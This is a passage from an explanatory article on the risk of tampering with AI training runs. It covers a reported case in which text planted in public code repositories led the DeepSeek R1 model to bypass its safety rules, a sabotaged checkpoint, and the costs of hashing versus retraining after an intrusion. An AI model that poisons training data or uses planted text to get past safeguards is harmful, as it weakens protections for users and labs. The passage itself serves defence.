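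There is little public evidence of real tampering, and none of the following cases involved an outside intruder with administrator rights. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this let users bypass the model's safety rules. Maruseac mentioned interns who damaged a checkpoint belonging to other interns, who then restarted training from it and got a less accurate model. Banerjee knows of few successful sabotage operations of any kind, but cautions that the most successful ones may never become public. Theft is easier to document because criminals advertise what they have stolen, as they did with Mistral's code.

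Hashing takes so little effort that a lab should do it no matter how unlikely tampering seems. Retraining is harder to justify. If it costs $100 million and the chance of tampering is 2 percent, it is worth the money only if using a tampered model would cause more than $5 billion in damage, even assuming retraining removes the risk completely. A lab that has evicted an extortion gang and found no sign of the gang's activity on its training systems could reasonably test the later checkpoints and keep them. If the intruder worked for a state and had write access to the training systems for six months, the lab should retrain any model it plans to trust with sensitive work.
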